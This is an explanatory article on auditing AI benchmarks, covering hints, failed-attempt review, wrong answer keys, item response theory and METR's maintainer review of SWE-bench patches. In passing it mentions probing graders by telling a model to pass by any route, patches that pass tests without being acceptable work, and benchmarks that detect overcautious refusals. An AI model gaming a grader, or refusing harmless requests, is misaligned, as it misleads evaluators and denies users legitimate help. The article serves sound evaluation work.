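A large improvement has two possible explanations. The hint may have supplied a fact that no solver could have known, or it may have done the thinking that the task was meant to test. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Cipher Bench*, provide a good example of the second. Their benchmark has 40 puzzles made of line drawings, and the solver has to work out from the pictures what to do. They picked ten puzzles and wrote two hints for each. One stated the puzzle's central rule. The other was a control, which described how to represent the puzzle but did not reveal the rule.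 Three models attempted each puzzle three times under each condition:

| Type of puzzle | No hint | Control hint | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial manipulation | 38.9% | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Logic and planning | 3.7% | 14.8% | 22.2% |
| Finding a rule from examples | 0% | 3.7% | 85.2% |
| Decoding with outside knowledge | 16.7% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| All ten puzzles | 12.2% | 16.7% | 51.1% |

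The control hint helped only slightly, so the improvement did not come merely from having more text. The models could solve most of the rule-finding puzzles once they knew the rule, but they could not find it themselves. Finding the rule was meant to be the hard part, so the improvement does not count against the benchmark.

That defence works only if solvers can discover the rule. Experts confirmed that the pictures contain enough evidence and lead to only one answer. But an expert who knows the answer may overestimate how easily someone else could find it. Bercovich compares some artificial tasks to a cipher that looks simple but can't be broken because only its inventor knows the answer it was built around. Having someone solve the puzzles without seeing the solutions would be better evidence that the rule can be discovered.

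To interpret a jump, makers need to ask whether a competent person could have worked out the added information from the files and the instruction. If so, the task can stay as it was; otherwise, the information belongs in the instruction.

Sometimes a hint barely changes the scores. *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents try to improve on published AI research, gave some agents the main idea of the method they were supposed to find. Its makers argue that if scores stay about the same, the agent's problem is carrying out the idea, not thinking of it. That is plausible when the grader is sound, but a broken grader could also keep scores the same. Bercovich therefore suggests temporarily naming the whole method in the instruction. If the agent still fails, the benchmark's makers should examine the grader.

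Evaluators also need to check the finished work after giving a hint. In a planning task from *The Agent's First Day* (2026), the agent had to read population densities from images and then choose the best set of channels. It scored 0.31 without help, 0.62 when given the correct densities, and 0.85 when told instead which kind of algorithm to use. But in the 0.85 run it had misread the densities, so its answer was wrong.

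### Where the attempts go wrong

A task's author should state what makes the task hard before anyone tests it. Reviewers can then read the failed attempts and see whether that difficulty caused the failures, a check that Bercovich calls "crux alignment". Suppose the hard part is meant to be recovering a damaged database, but every attempt fails while installing the database software. The score of zero then doesn't show whether models can recover databases, even if the reference solution passes.

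Bercovich recommends running attempts in batches of five and looking for what the failures have in common. In one case he describes, GPT-5 opened files in a text editor called nano, could not operate it and got stuck. That is a real weakness, but reporting it as a failure at the task's subject would be misleading. He also becomes suspicious when several attempts end in the same answer marked wrong, because the models may have fallen into the same trap or may be right.

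Kirgis and colleagues show how much such reading can change a result. They examined records of 13 models on the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, starting with tasks that fewer than 5% of attempts passed and on which the more capable models did relatively worse. They attributed a failure to the task only if the agent had followed the airline's written policy and reasonably carried out the customer's wishes, and the failure came from an ambiguous request or from an answer key that conflicted with the policy or the database.

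Reviewers found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had answer keys that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database, tools or grading. In one task, the tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin changed the price but not the cabin.

Their score was the chance that a model passes a task in all five of five attempts. The average was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 without faults, so it was 1.6% on the 25 faulty ones. Because they had looked for faults among tasks with low pass rates, some of the faulty tasks may also have been hard. But a team at Amazon had separately flagged 24 tasks, and 20 of those were among the 25. If 38% of the tasks in this version can still be passed by doing nothing, an agent that does nothing would have scored 38%, because it gets the same result every time. That is higher than the 13 models' average of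 20.8%.

Records of attempts can also reveal faults that don't show in the task files. When Dan and colleagues audited SWE-Bench Pro, they flagged 161 tasks by comparing the instructions with the tests and reference solutions, and 39 more by reading failed attempts. Another fault appeared only when an agent edited a file that the hidden tests also needed to change. The grader then could not install its tests, so 44 attempts by two systems failed.

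### Independent solutions and human baselines

A success by an independent solver who works only from the instruction, like the second engineers in the repair of SWE-Bench Pro, is stronger evidence than a reference solution. One success is still not conclusive, because the solver may make the same choice as the author by chance. But if the tests require one of two equally natural choices, three independent solvers have only a 12.5% chance of all passing, so a few more attempts make the fault much easier to notice.

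Evaluators can extend this check with a human baseline, giving several people the same instruction, tools and time as the models. The baseline can also show whether the models do worse than people, as with the easy questions in Humanity's First Exam.

Such tests take a lot of time, and Bercovich says some Terminal-Bench tasks have already taken their author and reviewer well over forty hours. Makers who lack the resources for a baseline on the whole benchmark could run one only on the tasks that no model passes, where a single human success would be most informative. Bercovich also wants reviewers who could solve the task themselves.

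### How much of the checking language models can do

AI models can read thousands of task files and records that people would never have time for. Several research groups have compared their findings with those of human reviewers. In this table, the third column shows how many of the known faults the models found, and the fourth shows how many of their findings matched a known fault:

| Study | Auditor and benchmark | Known faults found | Findings that matched |
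|---|---|---|---|
| Kirgis and colleagues | GPT-5, τ-bench airline tasks | 92% | 66% |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5, τ-bench airline tasks | 96% | 73% |
| Wang and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, Terminal-Bench 2 | 67% | 58% |
| Tu and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, BIXBench | 54% | 39% |
| Tu and colleagues | Five models together, BIXBench | 83% | unknown |

The best results, in the first two rows, are for flagging faulty tasks, while the other rows required the model to identify the particular fault. Half of the τ-bench airline tasks were faulty, so an auditor that flagged every task would have found all the faulty ones, and half of its flags would have been right. GPT-5 flagged 12 of the 25 sound tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged nine. The human reviewers had also started from a list that AI models produced, which probably made the models look better.

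The Terminal-Bench 2 result is more independent, because the benchmark's maintainers decided which faults to repair without seeing the auditor's findings. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) compared those findings with the 21 faults chosen for repair. The auditor had found 14 of them. The 58% in the last column is probably too low, because some of the auditor's other findings were real faults that the maintainers had missed.

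Wang and colleagues also audited 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and flagged major faults in 25.7% of them. People checked 56 of these findings and fully confirmed 73%. If that rate held for all the flagged tasks, nearly a fifth of the tasks audited would have a confirmed major fault, not counting any that the auditor missed. On nearly every benchmark where the researchers tried both approaches, the auditor flagged more major faults when it had records of attempts as well as task files than when it had task files alone.

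Models are particularly good at finding contradictions between files. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data analysis tasks that its makers and nine subject experts had reviewed. Models helped find 12 faults that the makers later confirmed. One instruction specified a file of heart recordings to analyse, but the reference solution used a different file. Another asked for drugs as SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, but the grader checked for their ordinary names.

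On BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, Tu and colleagues found that people and models missed different flaws. One reference solution silently left out two samples. All five models detected the omission, but the experts who had revised the benchmark did not, perhaps because it seemed natural to someone who knew the data. The experts noticed an ambiguous use of "frequency ratio" that no model detected.

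Auditing 50 tasks with all five models cost less than $15 but produced 383 findings, many of them duplicates or minor warnings. People still have to decide which findings are right. Engineers reviewing SWE-Bench Pro rejected the flags on 45 of 200 tasks, and OpenAI also had people judge the tasks its automated filter flagged. Most of the auditors in the table are no longer among the strongest models, so current models may do better.

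False alarms can make a benchmark worse if its makers accept them without question. Discarding every flagged task can remove the sound tasks that are hardest for models, and Bercovich warns that task writers who agree with everything an AI reviewer says end up with artificial tasks.

### The checks applied to one task

Suppose a chain of bakeries has a program that adds up each day's sales, and its totals for March are wrong. The task is to find the fault, repair the program and write the corrected totals to a file. The author says the difficulty is noticing that two shops are in another time zone, which makes the program count some late sales on the wrong day. Six models make five attempts each, and all 30 fail. The makers start with the cheapest checks:

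1. They run the empty answer, which fails, and the reference solution, which passes ten times out of ten in fresh containers. The grader therefore accepts at least one solution and does not reward inaction.
2. They look for infrastructure failures. Six attempts ended because a provider stopped responding. The makers repeat those six, and all of them run to the end but fail.
3. They tell a model to pass by any route. It finds no way past the grader.
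4. They read the 30 failed attempts. Nine never noticed the time zones. The other 21 did, corrected the dates and arrived at identical totals, which the grader rejected. The models had subtracted refunds on the day of the original sale, but the reference solution subtracts them on the day the shop pays them.
5. They add a sentence saying that refunds count on the day of payment, and 19 of 30 new attempts pass. With a control sentence that repeats the required file format, none do.
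6. They check whether a solver could have inferred the rule. The old program ignores refunds, the files contain no accounting policy, and both ways of counting are reasonable. The makers therefore keep the new sentence.
7. They give the revised instruction to an engineer who has not seen the reference solution. Her program passes.

The task now has a pass rate of 63%, and most of the remaining failures come from missing the time zone fault, as the author intended. Publishing the original pass rate of 0% would have suggested that no model could find this fault, although 21 of the 30 attempts had found it.

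If the added sentence had mentioned the time zones instead, the pass rate might also have risen, but the makers should then have removed the sentence, because a careful solver can discover the time difference from the list of shops and their cities in the files.

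## Whether scores agree with other evidence of the capability

Checking the bakery task took an engineer and dozens of new runs. Benchmark makers can do a simpler check with their existing records of which models passed which tasks. The models that pass a given task should usually be the ones that do well on the rest of the benchmark. If they are mostly the ones that do badly on the rest, the task may be faulty or may measure something different from the others.

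### How well one task separates models

*Item discrimination* is the correlation between models' results on one task and their scores on all the other tasks. It ranges from −1 to 1. Suppose five models take a benchmark with several hundred tasks, and four of those tasks give these results:

| Model | Score on the other tasks | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | pass | pass | fail | fail |
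| B | 75% | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| C | 60% | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| D | 45% | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| E | 30% | fail | pass | pass | fail |
| Item discrimination | | 0.87 | 0 | −0.87 | undefined |

Task 1 separates the stronger models from the weaker ones, while success on task 2 is unrelated to success on the other tasks. The two best models fail task 3 and the other three pass it, so its answer key may be wrong. Every model fails task 4, so the correlation can't be calculated for it. Adding more tasks like task 4 would lower every score without helping to rank the models.

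Five models are too few for a real analysis. If three passed a task by luck, there would be a one in ten chance that they were the best three, which would give the same 0.87 as task 1.

*Item response theory* describes each task with a curve that shows how the chance of passing rises with ability. The Rasch model, the simplest version, gives each task only a difficulty. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination parameter:

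P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty and a is how sharply the chance of passing rises around that difficulty. The information one task gives about a model's ability is

a²P(1 − P).

The next table applies these formulas to a weaker model with an ability of −0.5 and a stronger one with an ability of 0.5. The last column gives the information at an ability of 0, halfway between them.

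| Task | Weaker model passes | Stronger model passes | Gap | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp, suitable difficulty (a = 2, b = 0) | 27% | 73% | 46 points | 1 |
| Blunt, suitable difficulty (a = 0.5, b = 0) | 44% | 56% | 12 points | 0.06 |
| Sharp, far too hard (a = 2, b = 4) | 0.01% | 0.09% | 0.08 points | 0.001 |

An evaluator would need about 750 tasks of the third kind to learn as much as from one task of the first kind. As in the Rasch model, a task that is far too easy is as uninformative as one that is far too hard.

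### Answer keys that stronger models reject

Under the two-parameter model, a strong enough AI model will almost always pass. That doesn't hold when the answer key is wrong. One benchmark question asks which of two answers about business etiquette in Japan is better, and the key marks as better an answer claiming that women are expected to lead business meetings there. A weak model that guesses will match the key about half the time. A stronger model is more likely to reject the false claim, so it will match the key less often.

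The four-parameter model can describe this pattern:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

The floor, c, is the chance that a very weak model matches the answer key, for instance by guessing. The ceiling, d, is the chance that an extremely strong model matches it. On a hard question with a correct key, d should be close to 1.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used this idea to search for wrong answer keys. They collected 114 models' answers to 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. Four ask which response to a prompt is best, and three are multiple-choice tests of mathematics and science. After estimating each model's ability, they fitted two curves to each question, one with the ceiling fixed at 1 and one with it fixed at 0. They flagged the 874 questions where the second curve fitted better and ranked them by how much better it fitted.

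GPT-5.4 read other models' arguments for and against each answer key and judged 95% of the keys wrong among the top 200 flagged questions, not counting those where the better answer was a matter of taste. It judged that 81% of all 874 flagged questions had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the others. However, GPT-5.4 may share the mistakes of the strong models that rejected the keys. Removing it from the 114 models hardly changed the ranking of the flags, but this doesn't rule out mistakes that many models share.

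Much of the method's success comes from counting how many of the ten best models gave an answer different from the key. Ranking questions by that count gave 91.5% precision in the top 200. Benchmark makers who don't want to fit thousands of curves could start with this ranking.

The flagged keys also helped identify a model whose scores may be inflated. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model trained to rate other models' answers, agreed with 78% of the flagged keys on the benchmarks that compare responses, while similar models agreed with 38%. It may have learned the wrong keys from public data, but Land and Bikel could not check this because the model's training set is not public.

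A hard question can be mistaken for one with a wrong answer key. The method flagged six of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond as possibly having wrong keys, although two independent experts had to reach the official answer before a question could enter the benchmark. On these six, weaker models seem to have guessed, while stronger ones settled on the same plausible wrong option. If the keys are right, these are difficult questions that mislead capable models. An expert should therefore review a flagged question before it is deleted.

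The audit also needs models of widely varying ability. Precision among the top 100 flags was 98% with all 114 models, 90% with 29 and 71% with seven. Before fitting the curves, the researchers had to remove questions on which all the ordinary language models gave the same answer. They checked 27 questions by hand because all of those models disagreed with the answer key. A new benchmark built from model failures may consist largely of such questions, so this kind of audit becomes more useful once some models start to pass.

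### A harder test that discriminated better

MMLU-Pro shows that a harder replacement can also separate models better. It adds harder questions and more wrong options to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. The extra options make lucky guesses rarer. The questions were also selected more carefully and reviewed by experts.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) compares the discrimination of 567 MMLU questions with that of 978 MMLU-Pro questions. Grouping the questions by the share of models that passed them gives a fairer comparison than the overall averages:

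| Models that passed | MMLU questions | Average discrimination | MMLU-Pro questions | Average discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 144 | −0.02 | 86 | 0.06 |
| 20–40% | 172 | 0.14 | 86 | 0.29 |
| 40–60% | 175 | 0.42 | 152 | 0.47 |
| 60–80% | 74 | 0.46 | 281 | 0.59 |
| 80% or more | 2 | 0.38 | 373 | 0.50 |

The overall averages are 0.23 for MMLU and 0.46 for MMLU-Pro. If MMLU-Pro had the same mix of pass rates as MMLU, its average would be about 0.33, so roughly two-fifths of its advantage remains when the questions are equally difficult for the models that took them.

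The comparison has a serious weakness, because the two benchmarks were tested on different models. The MMLU results come from 66 models released before November 2023, and the MMLU-Pro results from 72 models released after June 2024. Correlations tend to be higher in a group of models whose abilities vary more, so MMLU-Pro's figures may be higher because the newer models vary more. The difference in the middle row is also small enough to be due to chance, and the last row includes only two MMLU questions.

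Even if the improvement is real, it may have come more from the expert review or the extra options than from the difficulty. In both tests, the questions that fewer than 20% of models passed had the lowest average discrimination. MMLU-Pro was also fairly easy for the newer models. More than a third of its questions had pass rates of 80% or higher among them, and those questions still discriminated much better than the hardest ones.

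### When every task rewards the wrong skill

High discrimination shows that the same models tend to do well on each of a benchmark's tasks, but the tasks may all be measuring the wrong thing. Suppose ten models can solve every problem in a mathematics benchmark, but five of them never write the answer in the format the grader requires. Those five score 0% and the other five score 100%. Every task then has a discrimination of 1, the highest possible value, although the models are equally good at mathematics and the benchmark has measured only whether they follow the format.

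Real benchmarks may have milder versions of this problem. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark articles and found that 21.1% of the benchmarks required structured formats that can themselves be difficult for models. They recommend testing the format separately and allowing retries, so that evaluators can tell formatting errors from failures at the task.

Results on individual tasks can reveal an irrelevant skill if only some tasks reward it. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* gives an example from bAbI, an older set of reading puzzles. One part is meant to test simple deduction, such as concluding that Emily is afraid of mice because she is a wolf and wolves are afraid of mice. The researchers grouped together questions that the same models tended to pass, and found that the groups followed the answers. All the questions with the answer "sheep" fell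 into one group, almost all those with "wolf" into another, and most of those with "mouse" or "cat" into a third. A model's score therefore depended partly on which animals it tended to name.

A benchmark can look more precise than it is if its precision is calculated as though its questions were independent. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed the results of more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard and found signs that questions depended on one another beyond what the models' abilities explained. If two questions reward the same quirk, the second adds less new information than an independent question would.

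When every task rewards the same irrelevant skill, however, there are no separate groups to find, so evaluators need evidence from outside the benchmark. Its scores should agree with other measures of the same capability and agree less with measures of different capabilities, which psychologists call convergent and discriminant validity. The scores should also predict how well models do the work the benchmark is supposed to represent.

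### Do benchmarks with the same label agree?

Most benchmark makers do not collect this evidence. Bean and colleagues found that 35.2% of the articles they reviewed compared the benchmark with others that test a similar capability, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting.

Makers must also say what a benchmark measures before anyone can choose the right comparisons. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) examined nine coding benchmarks from the launch reports for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. One had too little documentation to assess. The makers of only two of the other eight explicitly stated the capability they meant to measure. For the remaining six, the researchers inferred the capability from the tasks, using labels such as "bug fixing" and "software development". They did not systematically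 check whether the makers had tested validity in other ways, so the study is better evidence that makers leave their claims unstated than that the benchmarks are faulty.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight benchmarks that were saturated or had formatting problems. They then tested whether benchmarks with the same label ranked the models more similarly than benchmarks with different labels.

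Benchmarks labelled "reasoning" and "knowledge" do not appear to measure separate abilities. For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers predicted models' answers twice, once assuming a single shared ability and once assuming a separate ability for each benchmark. They measured the accuracy of the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the labels described separate abilities, the second method should have helped more when the two benchmarks had different labels. It helped less, improving accuracy by an average of 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, compared with 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks.

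Two kinds of safety benchmark passed the same test. One kind checks whether a model refuses harmful requests, and the other checks whether it avoids refusing harmless ones. Models that did well on the first tended to do badly on the second, and treating the two as separate abilities improved the predictions by 0.062. The makers of the second kind designed it to identify overcautious models, which the first kind could not do.

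Comparing labels can also show that a benchmark measures something unintended. One question in BBQ, a test of social prejudice, says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Models' rankings by accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Desai and colleagues note that developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result for a new model.

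Sharing a format, such as multiple choice or free answers marked by an AI judge, also predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a label. Two tests of refusal may disagree because only one is multiple-choice, and tests of unrelated abilities may agree because both use an AI judge. Agreement is better evidence when the two benchmarks use different formats and graders. A second benchmark with the same strict format as the mathematics benchmark would repeat its mistake.

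These findings come from tests with one prompt and one answer, so they do not show whether benchmarks for coding agents, which work through many steps, have the same problem.

### One scale for models and benchmarks

Comparing benchmarks is difficult if different models took them. Epoch AI deals with this by estimating the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks together. The method resembles item response theory, but with whole benchmarks in place of tasks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used this formula for the expected score:

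score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The researchers estimated all three quantities from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. This method can compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores connect their benchmarks.

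The formula shows another way a wide gap can mislead. At the time, the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other. Two models 0.2 units apart can score 60% and 40% on a steep benchmark (α = 4), but they differ by at most 5 points on a shallow one (α = 1). The best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year, so their score would climb from 10% to 90% in about two years on the steep benchmark and about eight years on the shallow one. A benchmark is steep when its tasks are similar in difficulty. Makers can therefore widen the gaps between today's best models by choosing tasks close to those models' limits, but the benchmark will stop being useful sooner. Epoch AI likewise says of its current index that steep benchmarks saturate quickly, while shallow ones separate models over a wider range.

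Ho and colleagues tested the combined scale against another measure by using it to predict METR's *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that the model completes half the time. The researchers fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. The combined scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizons. The median for the eighteen single benchmarks with enough data for the same test was 62%. SWE-bench Verified did worse than guessing the average time horizon for every model. FrontierMath explained 97%, but with only about ten models, which makes a high figure much easier to reach by chance.

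The result supports combining benchmarks, since each one's faults matter less in a combined score. But time horizons are also measured on test tasks, so the agreement does not show that either measure predicts useful work.

The method is least reliable for the newest and hardest benchmarks. When almost every model scores near zero, the scores fall on the flat part of the curve, where large differences in difficulty barely change them. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are. When ProgramBench launched, all nine models got 0% on its main score, so there was no ranking to compare with other rankings.

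### Models that are better at almost everything

Good agreement between two benchmarks can be weak evidence that they measure the same capability, because a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on most others. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A new mathematics benchmark that correlates at 0.7 with an established one therefore agrees with it only about as well as a typical benchmark from another category would.

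In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found the same tendency in 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Krakauer compares it with general intelligence, the factor psychologists use to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

A maker can check whether two benchmarks share anything more specific by removing the part of their agreement that general capability explains. If r₁₂ is the correlation between the two benchmarks, and r₁ and r₂ are their correlations with a measure of general capability, the remaining correlation is

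(r₁₂ − r₁r₂) / √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)).

Suppose two mathematics benchmarks correlate at 0.80 with each other, and at 0.85 and 0.90 with general capability. After controlling for general capability, the correlation between them is only 0.15, so they share little that is specific to mathematics. If they correlated at 0.90 with each other, the controlled correlation would be 0.59. The measure of general capability needs to exclude both benchmarks, because otherwise controlling for it would also remove some of what they share that is specific to mathematics.

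This calculation can also remove too much. If learning mathematics makes models better at everything, part of the general factor is mathematical ability. Benchmarks with a low remaining correlation add little evidence of a separate skill, but they may still measure mathematics.

Some of what looks like general capability may just be model size. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, Kearns (2026) found that methods borrowed from human intelligence research often extract a "capability" that mostly tracks the number of parameters. Kearns built a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities, which in turn influence the scores. This statistical model predicted results on benchmarks left out of the analysis better than observational scaling laws, which condense models' known benchmark scores into a few capability estimates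 and predict new results from those.

Comparing models of different ages can also inflate correlations. As Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* points out, models released years apart differ on almost any task. A benchmark could agree with others just because they all rank 2026 models above 2023 models. Buyers usually choose between models of the same generation, so agreement within a generation matters more to them. Desai and colleagues' main findings held when they analysed older and newer models separately.

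Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a smaller pattern that remains after removing the general factor, and names it after Anthropic's Claude models. Results from Ho and colleagues illustrate what such a pattern can look like. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicted and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. A single score for general capability would hide these differences, which are useful to someone choosing a coding model.

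Correlations also don't show whether the scores are too low. Tasks that no model can pass lower every score by the same proportion, so a benchmark with many of them can correlate well with every outside measure while greatly understating what the models can do. Checking whether scores are too low requires comparing them with results outside benchmarks.

### Would the project accept the work?

METR made such a comparison for SWE-bench Verified, which uses hidden tests to check whether a model has repaired a real software fault. In practice, a *maintainer*, one of the people who run a software project, reads each proposed change, or patch, and decides whether to merge it into the official code. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, covering 95 of the 500 tasks.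 METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a patch.

Maintainers don't always agree, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier. They accepted 68% of these, and METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted scores were still 24 points below the test scores on average, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

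What the benchmark got wrong depends on why the patches were rejected. Some did not solve the reported problem or broke other code, which are failures by any standard, and the tests missed them. Other patches worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Those rejections count against the benchmark if it is presented as a test of software engineering, but a test of whether a model can make faulty code work may reasonably ignore style.

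The maintainers' standard also changed how some models ranked. GPT-5 had the second-longest time horizon of the five models when judged by the tests, at 39 minutes, but tied for the shortest when judged by the maintainers, at 2 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first both times, although its time horizon fell from 50 minutes to 8. METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of the Claude models. The time horizons are rough estimates because SWE-bench Verified's tasks span only a narrow range of lengths, so the exact order is not very reliable.

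The study does not show that models cannot write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, while human programmers normally revise their work after a review. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without some of their usual automated checks. But METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current models may do better.

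METR also checked whether the tests had rejected valid patches. The maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task where this had happened. METR did not choose these patches at random, and there were too few to show how common such errors are. But the comparison shows that a benchmark can be too strict on some tasks and too lenient on many others, and that making it stricter everywhere would fix only the second problem.

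FrontierCode is harder in ways that address the maintainers' complaints. Maintainers wrote its tasks and criteria, and the criteria cover whether a patch follows the project's conventions and avoids unnecessary changes. Lower scores on such a benchmark could well be more accurate. However, an AI judge applies some of the criteria, and Berndt and colleagues point out that researchers still need to show that scores of this kind reflect code quality. Researchers could test this directly with METR's method, by having independent maintainers review patches that passed and patches that failed without knowing which were which.

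Even a maintainer's approval does not show that a model saves anyone time. METR tested this with experienced open-source developers in early 2025 and found that AI tools slowed them down, although the best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on their own. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that newer models seem to speed developers up. It also calls such trials unreliable now because some developers declined to take part or withheld some of their work, so the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw data suggest.
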